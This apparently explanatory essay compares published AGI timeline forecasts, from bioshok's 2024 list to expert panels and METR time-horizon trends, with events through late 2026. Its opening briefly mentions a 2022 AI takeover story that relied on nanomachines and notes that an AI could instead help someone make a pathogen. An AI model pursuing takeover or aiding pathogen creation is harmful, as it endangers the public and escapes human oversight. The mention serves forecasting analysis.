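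Years of progress are an imprecise measure. bioshok thinks 100 years' worth might include cures for most diseases, much slower ageing and robots that can do any physical job, but perhaps not mind uploading or manufacturing with atomic precision. How long each would take is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes choosing a particular technology, stating what the AI can do, and estimating the time or resources needed to develop the technology, and says almost nobody does this. The answers could matter for safety as well as prosperity. The takeover story that bioshok described in 2022 relied on nanomachines, which a shortage of equipment might delay. But an AI could do catastrophic harm without nanomachines, for example by helping someone make a pathogen in an existing laboratory.

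## How the forecasts compare with Western forecasters up to 2026

All six forecasts in bioshok's January 2024 list first appeared in English, so comparing bioshok with Western forecasters mostly means looking at what the same forecasters predicted later. bioshok's own contribution is to choose which forecasters to include and to argue from their dates that preparing is urgent.

That choice leans early, though not to the extreme. In a LessWrong discussion in November 2023, three forecasters estimated how long it would take until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 4 years (about 2027), Ajeya Cotra's was 13 (about 2036), and that of Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, was 40 (about 2063). bioshok's list, from two months later, includes Cotra's 2022 estimate of 2040 but omits Kokotajlo and Erdil. The latest date among its current forecasts is 2047, from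 the survey of researchers. Later dates appear in the text only through Epoch's model-based average, without a named person defending them.

### What bioshok's forecasters said next

Shane Legg's forecast has hardly moved. He was predicting AGI around 2028 on his blog by 2011 at the latest, and in December 2025 he still gave a 50% chance that what he calls minimal AGI, an AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people can, would arrive by 2028. bioshok, however, cited Legg's 50% by 2028 as a sign that expectations had changed.

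Geoffrey Hinton repeated his range of 5–20 years in August 2025, which moved it in calendar years from 2028–2043 to 2030–2045. A commenter under *The case for AGI by 2030* suspects technology executives of always keeping the breakthrough the same number of years away, but Hinton isn't an executive, and two years is a small shift for a range that wide.

Sam Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Three thousand days would end in late 2032, close to the 2031 date that bioshok attributed to him. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model qualified as AGI. Siegler (2026) quotes more guarded remarks in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and,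 when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". These descriptions are too vague to score a forecast against, so his claim doesn't show that the 2031 date came true five years early.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, still places AGI in the future. In October 2026 he moved his forecast from around 2030 to 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026). He defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he proposes an "Einstein Test" for it. It would train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and check whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Almost no human could pass this test, so Hassabis and his colleague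 Legg are forecasting very different events, even though they give nearly the same year.

The median forecast on Metaculus's main AGI question was 2031 when bioshok wrote. In February 2025 it was early 2030 (Growiec, 2025), and it moved later again during 2025.

### The 2026 expert panel

The closest thing to a new researcher survey is a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026, alongside those of superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical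 tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Because those dates apply only if it happens, the overall chance is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039. Multiplying medians is only approximate, but 20% by 2039 is clearly more cautious than the 25% by 2030 in Epoch's judgement-based average, the higher of the two figures bioshok relied on. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047.

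The panel's shorter-range forecasts suggest that it is too cautious. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take a human expert. The median expert expected the best horizon at 80% success to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Experts gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and superforecasters gave the same chance by 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes only 1.4 doublings, and the horizon had recently been doubling every four to six months, so the trend points to around the end of 2026. However, the time horizon covers only software tasks, while the panel's AGI test covers all occupations.

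### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

*AI 2027* made its authors look more certain of 2027 than they were. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that 2027 was roughly their mode, the year they considered most likely. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with new medians, which made the change in their forecasts look bigger than it was.

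Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts did move later, though. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035, for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo said that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland had corrected the group's forecasting model and taken account of METR's July 2025 finding that experienced developers took 19% longer on their own projects when they used AI. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a new model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before that point.

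Three months later, both men moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Because of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an AI would need to take over all coding, from three years of work to one.

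Together, these two changes bring the date from a simple extrapolation forward by nearly two years. A year's work is about 2,000 hours. Reaching that from 3.1 hours in May 2026 takes 9.3 doublings, or 37 months at the new rate, which gives mid-2029. With the old assumptions, it takes 10.9 doublings of 5.5 months each, which gives spring 2031. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was mid-2028, earlier than either date, because growth can speed up in his model.

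The gap between AI's test scores and its practical usefulness had also closed. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February, nine months after its release.

In the middle of 2026, AI Futures Project tried a method that doesn't need time horizons. Kokotajlo guessed that AI already made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. Extrapolating from company revenue gave a similar date, and the group found the agreement mildly encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three methods were independent, because the same people chose the inputs and admit they may have leaned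 towards what they already believed. Their forecasts now also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by governments wouldn't count against them.

Other forecasters moved the same way. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the medians of individuals who have made at least two dated forecasts. Metaculus, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved later between 2025 and 2026, and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours was the only one to move earlier during 2025. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier. The companion post, *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), notes that definitions were matched loosely and forecast dates were rounded. It also notes that forecasters who can guess the direction of their next revision should make it now. Such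 widely shared swings within a year suggest that forecasters react strongly to the latest models.

### The case for later dates

Erdil's forecast had also moved earlier, but in April 2025 he still didn't expect AI to automate all remote work until about 2045. He thinks AI lacks many abilities that people take for granted, such as staying on course through a long project, and that acquiring each one will take far more computing power. He also doubts that AI researchers could speed up progress much by thinking alone, because they need computers for their experiments. bioshok's question about research capital concerns the same sort of bottleneck.

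Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. When asked what the bottlenecks were, he replied, "Actually making it work" (quoted in FutureSearch, 2025). FutureSearch's forecasters, who had contributed to *AI 2027*, had predicted that superhuman coding would take about three times as long as their co-authors expected.

The disagreement is largely about whether AI's success at software will carry over to other work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that, by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided that the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it predicts success only on tasks that would take a person hours or days. Someone who focuses on the first figure will expect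 AGI soon, but that figure doesn't apply to work that is hard to check, such as a chief executive's strategy, or to employers who need 90% reliability. Even forecasters impressed by recent progress consider the earliest dates unlikely. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6%.

Set side by side, with the event and the date of each forecast, the main figures are:

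| Forecaster | Made | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | December 2025 | AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people can | 50% by 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range | 2028 or 2029, no probability |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 50% by about mid-2029 |
| Metaculus | February 2025 | Main AGI question | 50% by early 2030 |
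| Lifland | April 2026 | Same as Kokotajlo | 50% by about mid-2033 |
| Cotra | November 2023 | AI that can do 99% of remote jobs | 50% by about 2036 |
| Hinton | August 2025 | AGI | 2030–2045, no probability |
| Erdil | April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | 50% by about 2045 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the expert panel agrees AGI exists | 40% by 2047 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Same as superforecasters | 40% by 2050 |

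### The early forecasts against events

In the X post from about late 2022, bioshok forecast that AI would reach human computing capacity by 2026. Machines had arguably done so already, measured by operations per second or the computation used in training, and by 2026 they were far ahead. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, its 2025 model. That is more than a human brain performs in thirty years, even if each signal at a synapse counts as a hundred operations.

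If the claim was about the number of parameters, it was probably wrong. Matching the brain's synapses would take at least 100 trillion parameters, and the largest models whose size is public have only a few trillion. The trend toward larger models broke in 2022, when DeepMind researchers showed that developers could get better results from smaller models by training them on more data. Companies keep the size of their best models secret, so the claim may still have been right.

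The forecast date for weak AGI, around 2028, has not yet arrived, but most of the test now looks easy. In 2023 GPT-4 scored at about the 89th percentile on SAT mathematics, well above the required 75th, and 87.5% on a robust version of the Winograd challenge, against a pass mark of 90%. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 picked the AI as the human 73% of the time. Models have improved a lot since GPT-4. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, GPT-4 scores 126, while GPT-6 Astra scored 169 in September 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November.

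Two conditions are still hard to meet. A model that has read much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than the nine SAT exams allowed, and the same system must also learn Montezuma's Revenge from under 100 hours of play. Specialist programs mastered the game years ago with far more practice, but a program that only plays Atari games doesn't count. Read strictly, the conditions rule out the leading models because of how they are trained, however capable they are. Read more loosely, the models of autumn 2026 have probably met them, more than a year before the date that bioshok relayed. Under the strict reading, that date could still prove right, but the January 2026 median that replaced it was too early.
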